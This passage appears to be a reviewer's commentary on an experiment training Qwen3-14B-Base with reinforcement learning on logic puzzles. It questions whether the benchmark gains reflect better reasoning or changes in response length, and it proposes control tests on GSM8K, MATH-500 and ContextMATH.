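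Two findings suggest that longer chains of thought don't fully explain the improvement. Models trained on puzzles whose only logical connectives were "if-then" and "and" also began to write long chains of thought, but their benchmark average rose by less than 3 points. The RL model's longer reasoning was also mostly sound. Wang and colleagues used a theorem prover to check the facts asserted in its correct solutions and found that 94.6% of them followed from the puzzle. In 89.4% of those solutions, the earlier assertions were enough to establish the final answer.

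This shows that the model reasons properly about the puzzles, but not that it uses the same skill on contest mathematics. Testing the untrained model with its thinking mode on and giving both models the same number of tokens would show how much of the gain remains without the advantage of length.

In the counterexample experiment, training may have raised scores by shortening the model's responses. The untrained model often reasoned until it ran out of tokens, and training on one-line answers could have taught it to stop in time. Counting unfinished answers before and after training, on GSM8K as well as MATH-500, would distinguish this effect from a gain in reasoning.

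None of the main tests uses long mathematical stories. GSM8K problems are a few sentences long. Some logic puzzles run to about 3,000 tokens, but they are lists of explicit rules, so the model never has to decide which relations in a story matter. CoQA requires reading passages, and the RL copy did much better on it than the SFT copies. However, CoQA involves no mathematics, and all the scores were very low. The most useful next test would be to give ContextMATH, in both its original and story forms, to Qwen3-14B-Base and its three trained copies.
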